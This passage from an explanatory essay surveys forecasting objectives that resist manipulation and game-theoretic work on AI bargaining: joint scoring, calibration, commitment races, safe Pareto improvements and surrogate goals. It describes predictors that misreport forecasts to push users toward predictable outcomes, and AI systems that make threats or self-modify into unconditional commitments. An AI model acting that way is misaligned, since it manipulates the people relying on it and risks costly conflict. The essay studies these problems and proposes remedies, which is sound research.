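- Developers compare many training methods and keep the one with the highest total score. The comparison favours methods that steer, even if each method contains a stop-gradient.
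- Training gives the right incentives, but the finished model pursues a different objective in situations it hasn't met before.

A stop-gradient also doesn't determine which fixed point the predictor reaches. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. As the predictor adjusts towards the true probability of a run, a forecast that starts below 60% moves towards 10%, and one that starts above 60% moves towards 90%. A predictor that starts at 61% instead of 59% therefore helps to make a run almost certain instead of unlikely. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest relying on such predictors where there is only one fixed point and it is desirable.

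When several different forecasts would each prove accurate if made, a predicted agent may be able to choose among them. Suppose a contractor finishes reliably whenever the forecast is at least 90%, and half the time otherwise. If the predictor is stuck at 50%, the contractor can raise the forecast by finishing every job for a while. Once the forecast passes 90%, the contractor can return to its usual behavior and a high forecast will remain accurate. The contractor gains this influence by actually finishing jobs, which also benefits the lender.

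Although this objective removes the predictor's incentive to steer, it doesn't stop the agent from influencing the predictor in less benign ways. With squared error and suitably shrinking steps, the predictor's forecast is the average of the agent's past behaviour. An agent can exploit such a predictor by changing its behaviour at the right time, as Deng, Schneider and Sivan's agent did.

### Forecasts for each possible decision

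Much of a forecast's influence comes from how its user responds to it. A user can try to remove that influence by asking for a separate forecast for each possible response. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A predictor that gives a single number and accounts for how the hospital will use it gets its best score by reporting exactly 70%. The patient then gets no extra care, and the outcome is highly predictable.

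Separate forecasts of the risk, 90% without extra care and 20% with it, would solve this if the predictor were honest. But the hospital can check only the forecast for the option it chooses. If both forecasts are honest, the hospital gives extra care, and the expected squared error is 0.16. If the predictor instead claims that the risk with extra care is 95%, the hospital withholds that care and never finds out that the claim was false. The expected squared error, now measured on the 90% forecast, is only 0.09.

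Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule can ensure both that a single forecaster is honest about the best action and that the user always takes it. Symmetric rules treat all outcomes alike, so the designer doesn't have to specify which ones are good. In the paper's example, the user wants a project to succeed, which happens 50% of the time under action A and 25% of the time under action B. Under the logarithmic score, honest forecasts lead the user to choose A and give the forecaster an expected score of −0.69. If the forecaster instead claims that A succeeds only 20% of the time, the user chooses B and the expected score rises to −0.56, because B's failure is easier to predict.

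Researchers had already found ways around this result, at a price. A user can take every action with some probability, including terrible ones, or can pay the forecaster according to how good the outcome is, which requires spelling out what counts as good. Hudson's solution is to make several forecasters compete. Each one receives its own score for the action taken, minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters,

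Forecaster 1's payoff = s(p₁, outcome) − s(p₂, outcome),

where p₁ and p₂ are their forecasts for that action and s is a strictly proper, symmetric rule. Moving the user towards a more predictable action raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains. The user compares actions by the most favourable forecast that each one receives.

The table applies this to Othman and Sandholm's example. Both forecasters honestly report 25% for B.

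| Forecaster 1 on A | Forecaster 2 on A | Action taken | Forecaster 1's payoff | Forecaster 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | A | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | A | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 20% | B | 0 | 0 |

A forecaster who lies alone no longer changes the decision and loses 0.22. If both lie, the user takes B, but then either could gain 0.22 by reporting the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the user takes the best action and gets honest forecasts for it. Among symmetric rules, only this zero-sum form can achieve that in general, so developers are unlikely to arrive at it by accident.

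The forecasts for actions that the user rejects may still be somewhat inaccurate. A user who needs those to be accurate too can randomise among the actions it finds acceptable, without ever taking a terrible one. The actions also have to be specific. For example, a diner who asks only which restaurant to visit leaves the forecaster free to influence what they order. Hudson shows that the user can search a long list of detailed actions by repeatedly halving it, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 actions.

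### How far does competition work?

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities of the outcomes, and a simulated user favoured actions with better predicted results. Hudson deliberately let the predictor learn from its effect on the user's choice during training.

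Without competition, the predictor became very accurate about the actions the user chose, because it pushed the user towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's payoff stopped improving. When predictors were trained in zero-sum competition, accuracy across all the actions and the user's payoff both kept increasing. This happened both when a predictor competed against an exact copy of itself and when two slightly different versions of the same network competed.

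In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate the user. Competition against an exact copy worked about as well as removing the part of the gradient that ran through the user's choice (a form of stop-gradient). Competition between slightly different versions removed the manipulation faster and left the predictor more accurate. These experiments used small artificial problems, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for how well it would work in a large model.

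The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose instead that forecaster 2 knows nothing and reports 50% for every action, and that the user averages the two forecasts. Forecaster 2's score is then the same whatever happens, so it no longer cancels forecaster 1's gain from steering. Forecaster 1 can report 20% for A, which lowers the average for A to 35%, below B's 37.5%. The user then takes B, and forecaster 1 gains 0.13. Using copies of one model avoids this difference in knowledge, but the copies might reason evidentially. Each copy would then expect the other to report whatever it reports, so it would expect a payoff of 0 from every report and have no reason to be honest.

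The predicted agent still has influence even when forecasters are honest. Suppose a user in the commitment game gets forecasts of what the agent will do after U and after D, and the agent sees the user's choice before acting.

| Agent's conduct | User's expected payoff from U | User's expected payoff from D | User's choice | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does what pays it most at the time | 0 | 2 | D | 1 |
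| Always plays R | 1 | 0 | U | 2 |
| After U, plays L 90% of the time; after D, plays R | 0.1 | 0 | U | 2.9 |

An agent that can't commit plays L after either of the user's choices. The forecasters report this, and the user gets its best outcome. In effect, conditional forecasts let the user lead. But an agent that can commit to a response to each choice can threaten to play R after D. Joint scoring makes the forecasters truthful about the agent, so they report the threat accurately, and the user gives in. The agent can get 2.9, more than its Stackelberg value, because it has committed to a set of responses instead of a single strategy.

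### Forecasting against any opponent

A predictor can also correct its past errors in a way that works whatever the agent does. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated in the long run against any opponent, even one that knows the forecaster's method. The version below is based on Foster's simpler 1999 proof. For a yes-or-no event, the forecaster divides the probabilities from 0 to 1 into equal bands, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2.

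For each band, the forecaster keeps two totals. If it has used the band n times and the event then happened k times, the band's excess is k minus n times the band's upper edge. Its deficit is n times the lower edge, minus k. In each round:

1. If some band has neither a positive excess nor a positive deficit, the forecaster announces the midpoint of that band.
2. Otherwise it finds two neighbouring bands where the lower one has a positive excess x and the upper one a positive deficit d. Such a pair must exist, because the lowest band can't have a deficit and the highest can't have an excess.
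3. It announces the midpoint of the lower band with probability d/(x + d), and the midpoint of the upper band with probability x/(x + d).

Suppose the event happened in 7 of the 10 rounds with a forecast of 0.45, and in 4 of the 10 rounds with a forecast of 0.55. The excess of the lower band is 7 − 5 = 2 and the deficit of the upper band is 5 − 4 = 1. The forecaster therefore announces 0.45 with probability 1/3 and 0.55 with probability 2/3.

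These probabilities balance the two risks. If the event happens, it increases the lower band's excess or reduces the upper band's deficit, and if it doesn't happen, the reverse is true. In either case the expected effects on the sum of the squared totals cancel, apart from a remainder of at most 1 per round. With m bands and T rounds, the average gap between forecasts and frequencies is therefore at most

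1/(2m) + √(m/T)

in expectation. For 10 bands and 10,000 rounds, that is 0.05 + 0.032, or about 0.08.

The agent may know the probabilities in step 3, but it must act without seeing which forecast the forecaster drew. Otherwise, a contrarian agent could act after reading 0.45 and not act after reading 0.55, making both forecasts wrong every time. The method therefore suits forecasts that only the user sees, for which calibration caps the agent's long-run gain at its Stackelberg value.

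Defensive forecasting, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk pioneered, works even if the agent reads the forecast first. Perdomo and Recht (2025) survey it in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*. The forecaster considers every possible forecast p and adds up its past errors, giving more weight to errors it made with similar forecasts. One simple choice of weights gives

S(p) = Σ (yₛ − pₛ) × (1 − |p − pₛ|),

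where pₛ is an earlier forecast and yₛ is 1 if the event then happened and 0 if it didn't. The rule is:

1. If S(p) is zero for some p, forecast that p.
2. If S(p) is positive everywhere, forecast 1.
3. If S(p) is negative everywhere, forecast 0.

S(p) changes smoothly, so one of these cases always applies. If S(p) is positive everywhere, past forecasts were too low, and a forecast of 1 can't be too low. The new error therefore never adds to the existing bias. After T rounds, S(p) lies between −√T and √T for every p, so after 10,000 rounds the bias averages at most 0.01 per round.

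Against a contrarian that acts only if the forecast is 0.5 or lower, the method starts with a forecast of 0.5 because it has no errors to correct in the first round.

| Round | Forecast | Does the agent act? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Yes | +0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | No | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | Yes | +0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | No | −0.75 |
| 5 | 0.42 | Yes | +0.58 |
| 6 | 0.64 | No | −0.64 |

Later forecasts cluster around 0.5, and the agent acts about half the time. Similar forecasts are right on average, although the agent defies each one. The weights can also depend on circumstances, such as the day of the week, so that the errors balance out on Mondays as well as overall.

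Neither method gives the forecaster a reason to steer, because both choose forecasts to offset past errors rather than to make future outcomes easier to predict. But defensive forecasting doesn't cap the agent's gain. Suppose a user wins 1 from the contrarian agent by correctly guessing whether it will act, and loses 1 to it by guessing wrong. If the user always follows the forecast, the user loses every round, although the agent's Stackelberg value is 0. Keeping the forecast private doesn't help if the agent knows the method, because the method is deterministic and the agent can calculate the forecast.

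### The objectives compared

| Objective | Are the forecasts people act on accurate? | Does the predictor gain by steering? | Is the agent's gain capped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proper scoring | Often not, if the agent reacts | Yes | No |
| Scoring only unread forecasts | Only if reading them changes nothing | No, unless people read other predictors' answers | No, if the agent knows which forecasts go unread and can commit or is predicted repeatedly |
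| Choosing from a safe list | Not necessarily | Yes, within the list | No |
| Stop-gradient training | Yes, if training settles | Not from the training objective itself | No, if the agent can change its behaviour over time |
| Joint scoring | Yes for the chosen action, if forecasters are equally informed | No, under the same condition | No, if the agent can commit to a response to each action |
| Randomised calibration | On average in the long run, if the agent can't see the draw | No | Yes, at the Stackelberg value in the long run, under the same condition |
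| Defensive forecasting | On average among similar forecasts | No | No, if the agent can see or calculate the forecast |

Most of these objectives address the predictor's incentives but not the agent's. Randomised calibration is the only one that caps the agent's gain, and it does not prevent gains up to that cap.

### Can prediction cope with agents that adapt to it?

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that no amount of predictive skill will be enough for an AI system that acts among people, institutions and other AI systems. They call a system "solipsistic" if its developers train it as if the world won't respond to it. The more aggressively such a system exploits past patterns, the more reason others have to change their behaviour, and the faster the patterns disappear.

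They consider the objection that this is only a harder prediction problem, which a more capable system could solve by modelling how others will adapt. Their answer has several parts:

- A widely deployed new system creates situations that have never existed, so past data can't show how people will respond.
- People who know about a forecast respond to it, so making the forecast changes what it is about.
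- There are too many people, organisations and algorithms to model together. Treating some of them as fixed makes the calculation possible but brings back the original mistake.
- If each side models the other's model of it, the predictor has to stop somewhere, and stopping again treats the other side as fixed.

As evidence, Trivedi and colleagues cite financial markets, where decades of increasingly sophisticated modelling haven't produced reliable long-range forecasts, and epidemics, where people's reactions to forecasts change how infections spread. They also cite experiments in which language models retaliated unforgivingly in repeated games and failed to coordinate. Those models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

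Foster and Vohra give the best reply to the points about reaction and regress. Their forecaster doesn't model the agent, so it never has to decide how many layers of reasoning to include. It only corrects its errors, and its calibration guarantee covers agents that adapt to it, as long as they can't see its random draws. Markets don't refute this reply, because a forecaster who can't beat the market can still be calibrated, for instance by saying that a share is about as likely to rise as to fall.

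The reply doesn't cover new situations, because a forecaster has no past errors to correct at the start, and the guarantee may be weak until thousands of rounds have passed. It also doesn't answer Trivedi and colleagues' main concern, which is how a society ends up with one stable pattern of behaviour instead of another. In the group of ten that needs six cooperators, a calibrated predictor could keep correctly forecasting that nobody will cooperate. Choosing the better pattern requires an objective beyond accuracy, and a predictor with such an objective has a reason to steer the group's behaviour.

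Trivedi and colleagues want developers to test systems against others that adapt during the test, and to design institutions in which people and AI systems can settle such choices together. They acknowledge that the tests would also have to cut off the regress at some depth. They mention that training could use prediction markets, which tie rewards to real events instead of a measure that the system can game. But people can game real events too, as traders did when they pushed the price of Bitcoin in the last ten seconds of a betting window.

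Their remaining argument would apply even to a perfect predictor. In an open society, people affected by an important decision can challenge it, supply information the decision-maker lacks and demand reasons. A correct forecast of what they would have said doesn't let them do any of this. The argument concerns who may act on a forecast and under what rules, so no choice of scoring rule can answer it.

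## Can the user of a forecast protect itself by how it acts?

Even randomised calibration lets the agent gain up to its Stackelberg value. Whoever acts on the forecast, which in the commitment game is the predictor, can try to reduce this gain by changing how they respond. Suppose the predictor commits in advance to a way of responding and tells the agent.

If the predictor ignores the forecast and always plays D, a strategic agent plays L, because R would now give the agent 0 instead of 1. The predictor then gets 2, compared with 1 from best-responding to the forecast. But some agents may play R whatever the predictor does, perhaps because they can do nothing else. Against these fixed agents, always playing D gives the predictor 0, while best-responding gives it 1. If a share s of agents are fixed, always playing D averages 2(1 − s) and best-responding averages 1, so ignoring the forecast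 is better if fewer than half of the agents are fixed.

A forecast is useful when agents differ for reasons unrelated to the predictor's response, but responding to it also rewards agents that choose their conduct to get that response. Suppose that by ignoring the forecast, the predictor gains h from each strategic agent and loses g on each fixed one. Ignoring it is then better if the share of fixed agents, s, is below h/(g + h). In the commitment game, h and g are both 1, so the threshold is 1/2. In Chicken, a predictor that always drives straight gets 4 instead of 2 from a strategic agent, but −10 instead of 2 from one that can't swerve, so the threshold is 2/14, or about 14%.

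The predictor can also act on a forecast of R only part of the time. Suppose it plays D when the forecast is L, and when the forecast is R it plays U 49% of the time and D otherwise. A strategic agent now earns 0.98 on average from R, slightly less than the 1 it earns from L, so it plays L. Against fixed agents that play R, the predictor still chooses the response that suits it almost half the time.

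| Predictor's policy | Payoff from a strategic agent | Payoff from a fixed agent | Average with 40% fixed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always best-responds | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Always plays D | 2 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Answers R with U 49% of the time | 2 | 0.49 | 1.40 |
| Answers R with U only if the agent is fixed | 2 | 1 | 1.60 |

In Chicken, when the predictor forecasts that the agent will drive straight, it can swerve almost 6/7 of the time and a strategic agent will still prefer to swerve. This policy beats best-responding if fewer than about 54% of agents are fixed.

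These figures depend on strategic agents knowing the policy and believing that the predictor will follow it. Once the predictor has foreseen R, playing D lowers its own payoff by 1, so it needs a way to commit to playing D.

### Choosing not to know

A predictor that never sees the forecast needs no resolve to ignore it. Schelling observed in 1960 that a threat works only if it reaches its target. A child crying too loudly to hear a threat can't be deterred by it, and nobody can intimidate a witness held in custody where instructions can't reach him. Similarly, an agent gains nothing by playing R if it knows the predictor won't find out in time. A predictor that looks only some of the time, as Alice does with Bobble's AI, keeps part of this protection.

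The main difficulty for the predictor is proving that it isn't looking. Once it has convinced everyone of this, it does even better by looking in secret, because it can then respond correctly to fixed agents. Strategic agents therefore have reason to suspect it, and in the commitment game they should play R once they believe the probability that it is looking exceeds 50%. The predictor can visibly return an agent's source code unread, but it can't easily show that it hasn't thought about what the agent will do.

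### Committing first

A predictor that commits to D before the agent decides becomes the leader. It can do better by committing to a rule, such as answering R with U 49% of the time, because the rule still uses the forecast. But the predictor has to know the agent's payoffs to choose the percentage. If the agent gets 2.1 instead of 2 when it plays R and the predictor plays U, a 49% chance of that outcome is worth 1.03 to the agent. The agent then plays R, and the predictor averages 0.49, less than half of what it would get by best-responding.

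The agent can also commit to R before it learns of the predictor's rule. It then becomes a fixed agent, and both sides get nothing each time the predictor plays D.

### Refusing to reward exploitation

The best policy in the table yields to agents that would play R anyway, but not to those that play R only because the predictor would yield. A functional reasoner that refuses blackmail applies the same idea. In the commitment game, the predictor could test for exploitation by forecasting what the agent would do against someone who always plays D. A strategic agent would play L, while a fixed one would still play R.

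An agent that anticipates this test can pass it by fixing its behavior in advance. For example, a developer might train an agent to always play R because predictors yield to such agents. To detect the exploitation, the predictor would have to work out what the developer would have done if predictors never yielded to fixed agents. A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that refusing to yield to such an agent makes sense because it punishes the earlier decision to become fixed. If exploiters often use such agents, others will come to suspect every fixed agent, which discourages the tactic but also harms agents that really have no choice.

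What the agent "would have done otherwise" also depends on which alternative the predictor has in mind. In the commitment game, the agent would play L whether the predictor always played D or couldn't see its choice. In Chicken, the agent would swerve if the other driver were certain to go straight, but it might drive straight if the other driver couldn't see what it will do, since driving straight is part of one of the ordinary equilibria. Driving straight would then count as exploitation when compared with the first case but not with the second.

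An agent doesn't need to judge the other side's motive if it refuses unfair bargains with a probability that depends on how unfair they are. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky proposes accepting unfair bargains rarely enough that the other side gets less on average than it would from a fair one. Suppose one player proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the other refuses. A responder who thinks $5 each is fair can accept a demand for $6 slightly less than 5/6 of the time. The proposer then averages just under $5, so it gains nothing by asking for more.

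This rule needs a standard of fairness, and the two sides may not share one. If the proposer sincerely believes that $6 is fair, they fail to agree about one time in six, and if it believes that $9 is fair, about four times in nine. The loss is small when their standards are close. If the responder instead rejected every demand above $5, a difference of one cent would lose the whole $10.

### Commitment races

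In Chicken, each driver would rather be predicted and get 4 than respond and get 2, so each has a reason to commit before finding out what the other will do. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this incentive could lead advanced AI systems to make disastrous commitments.

His argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent threatens others when it expects them to yield, and it yields to credible threats. An agent is influenced by whatever commitments it has learned of or worked out by the time it decides, so committing first doesn't depend on clock time. All sides would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early, when it knows least.

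The payoffs in Chicken show how two sensible drivers can crash. Suppose a driver who waits will see whether the other has committed and swerve if so, and both swerve if neither commits. Let p be the probability that the other driver commits without waiting. Committing is then worth 4(1 − p) − 10p, and waiting is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, so committing is better if p is below 1/13. If each driver believes the other's probability of committing is below 1/13, both commit and both get −10.

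The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, gives a similar example in a 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's.

Commitments to resist bullying can also clash. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs independently modify themselves to punish anyone who demands more than is fair, but they use different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose the first AI can get 1 as long as the second gets no more than 1/2, and loses 2 for each unit the second gets beyond that. The Nash solution gives the first AI 1 and the second 1/2, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky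 solution gives each of them 2/3. If each AI adopted the standard that favours it, each would see the other as a bully, and they could end up at war.

One objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could commit itself much more firmly than a person by altering its own code, could prove the commitment more easily, and might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He also points out that brutal threats do occur among people, especially where nobody enforces order. He says he holds his claims weakly and isn't certain the problem is big.

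### Can capable agents avoid the race?

An agent gains nothing by committing early against an opponent that uses graded refusal. But this deters the agent only if it knows this before it commits, and an agent racing to commit first has an incentive to do so before finding out.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an agent can take as long as it likes to think about what to demand, provided that it doesn't simulate the other side until it has committed. This is because a threat can't influence an agent that hasn't seen it. If both sides follow this plan, each has to choose a demand that is likely to be compatible with the other's.

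The post adds a graded punishment in case the demands overlap. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie:

1. Each initially gets 50%.
2. Each destroys whatever the other holds above the 49% it was willing to leave, so both are down to 49%.
3. Each then destroys a further 0.5% for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. This lowers both shares, which leads to more destruction, until each side has 47%.

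With a small overlap, each side therefore loses 3% of the pie instead of everything. But the loss grows quickly as the overlap increases. If both sides demanded 60% under the same rule, each would get 20%.

Within days, the post's author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to any opponent that had made itself immovable without knowing about the exception. The exception would save the agent from some conflicts, and it couldn't encourage opponents to become immovable, because it covers only those that didn't know about it. But if agents reason this way, they benefit from becoming immovable early after all. The author also came to doubt that an agent could think carefully about what to demand without accidentally imagining the other side accurately enough to be influenced by it. The author still thinks that graded punishment could stop a small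 overlap from escalating.

Another reply is that advanced agents will be updateless, sticking to the policy that looked best in advance, so nothing they learn about an opponent can make them abandon it. But which policy looks best depends on the agent's initial beliefs. An updateless driver who initially thinks p is 1/20 may adopt a policy of driving straight whatever happens, and two such drivers will crash. The driver could instead plan to swerve on learning that the other has committed, but this plan gives the other driver a reason to commit. No rule for choosing which information to act on is safe for every agent regardless of its beliefs.

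Defenders answer that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it responds to information as its earlier self would have wanted. That is true of each agent separately, but two agents with different initial beliefs can still adopt conflicting policies. Greater intelligence may not solve this either, because it helps agents exploit each other as well as coordinate. Similarly, a Go system that improves gets better at beating ordinary players, but not at beating copies of itself.

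Conditional commitments are another possible remedy. Each AI in the 60% example could promise to withdraw its demand if the other had made an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that this may fail because an AI known to withdraw gives the other a reason to demand more, so both may prefer to commit unconditionally.

*Boomerang* proposes a protocol that tries to remove this temptation with a delay. All commitments go on a shared, time-stamped record and become binding only after a fixed period, during which their makers can revoke them. Only the party that committed later may make its final decision depend on the other's. Both parties submit their final decisions in a coded form that others can check later but can't read in advance, so neither can pressure the other by announcing its decision early. Suppose Alice commits to driving straight, and Bob does the same a second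 later because he hasn't yet heard about her commitment. Bob can then decide to revoke his commitment if Alice keeps hers, so Alice keeps her commitment and Bob swerves.

The delay helps when both sides have committed by accident, but it doesn't remove the reward for committing first. A commenter on the post objects that Alice would do better to make an irrevocable commitment outside the shared record. The author accepts that the protocol works only if committing through the record is easier or more credible than the alternatives, and considers this the hardest part of the proposal.

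### Making conflict less costly

If the parties can't prevent incompatible commitments, they may still be able to make the resulting conflict less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off as before, however they would have played the original.

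In one example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative, who chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. A country without an army loses badly to a country with one, so both normally raise armies. If both then demand the desert, they go to war.

The countries can agree to tell their representatives not to raise armies and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

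| | Original game | What the representatives are told to pursue | What the countries really get |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Aliceland demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. The only difference is that when both demand the desert, each country gets 1 instead of −3. If each representative demands it a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, war would break out one time in 16 without the agreement, and the agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries can see that neither can lose from the agreement without knowing how often war would have occurred or agreeing on who deserves the desert.

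The argument makes two assumptions. The first is that representatives never choose an action that is worse than some other action no matter what the other side does, and that removing such actions doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

A safe Pareto improvement of this kind leaves a leader's advantage in place. If Aliceland could make Bobbesia refrain by being predictably aggressive, it still can. The agreement only reduces the damage when both countries try this.

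### Redirecting threats

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob instructs his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same and is as likely to succeed, but if Bob's agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob is not harmed.

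Unlike a policy of never giving in, a surrogate goal doesn't make Alice worse off, so she has less reason to resist it. But if the agent cares equally about both outcomes, Alice has no reason to switch to the harmless threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore describes an agent that cares slightly more about the surrogate goal.

The 2026 paper used 101 scenarios to test whether language models could treat the two kinds of threat alike. Training the model further on examples and using a three-step method both worked much better than explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt. The three-step method used separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat it replaced, and respond to the translation. Both methods matched the model's normal responses about equally well, but the three-step method had fewer side effects in other situations. The experiments measured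 how the threatened agent responded, not whether threateners would switch to surrogate threats.

### Would each side agree?

A change that benefits everyone can still fail if each party fears that accepting it will weaken its position. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study this problem for players that submit programs able to read each other's code. Each program has a default way of playing. If the defaults clash, the programs compare the improvements they would accept and adopt one they have in common.

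In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. Slot 1 gives the first side a payoff of 3 and the second side a payoff of 1, slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 gives each side 1. If the assistants don't agree, both sides get nothing. Each assistant might insist on its favourite slot because it expects the other to yield. With renegotiation, they can still insist, but they fall back on slot 3 if they clash.

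DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player is always willing to renegotiate at least to the point where it gets the worst payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. In this example, that payoff is 1 for each side, from slot 3. A player that insists on its favourite slot can't gain from this fallback, since it would get at least as much by conceding. One of these assumptions is that players don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

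Without such a result, players might each insist on a different safe Pareto improvement and recreate the original conflict. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) found that, in randomly generated games, letting players pay each other made such improvements much more common but tended to make choosing among them harder.

Making conflict less harmful may also encourage larger demands, as insurance can encourage people to take risks. The other side will therefore want to know that an agent isn't demanding more because of the agreement, but it is difficult, again, to define what the agent would have done otherwise. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes an agent that demands 60% whether or not the other side joins the agreement, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't join. The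 agreement has raised the agent's demand if the baseline is that 50%, but not if it is the 60% the agent demands when the other side doesn't join. Researchers haven't settled which baseline matters.

### What the parties have to verify

Aliceland's instructions have to depend on Bobbesia giving matching ones. Otherwise Bobbesia could raise an army and get a payoff of 5, leaving Aliceland with −5. Each side must therefore see the other's instructions and trust that they are binding. A surrogate goal requires Alice to believe that Bob's agent really cares about burnt money. Renegotiation requires even more, because each program has to check what the other would have done in different circumstances. The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes to find out whether surrogate goals can avoid this last requirement, since verifying that an AI's goals have changed might be enough.

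Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that nobody can inspect goals in this way when people make the decisions in their own heads. They propose agreements that others can check afterwards by watching what the parties do. The players first agree which real actions will follow from each combination of moves in a "token game", which has no consequences of its own. They then write down their moves, and courts or concern for reputation can enforce the agreement.

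Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper gives an example based on a version of Chicken in which a crash gives each driver a payoff of −9. One driver has an extra option that it would normally never choose, but that gives the two a larger total to share. By agreeing to use this option and make payments, they can turn every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5. If neither yields, each driver then gets −2 instead of −9. A driver who yields gets 3 instead of 1, and one who wins still gets 5. The drivers need to verify only the written moves, the actions and the payments.

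AI systems might be able to verify much more by reading each other's code, but *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that this transparency can also make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive.
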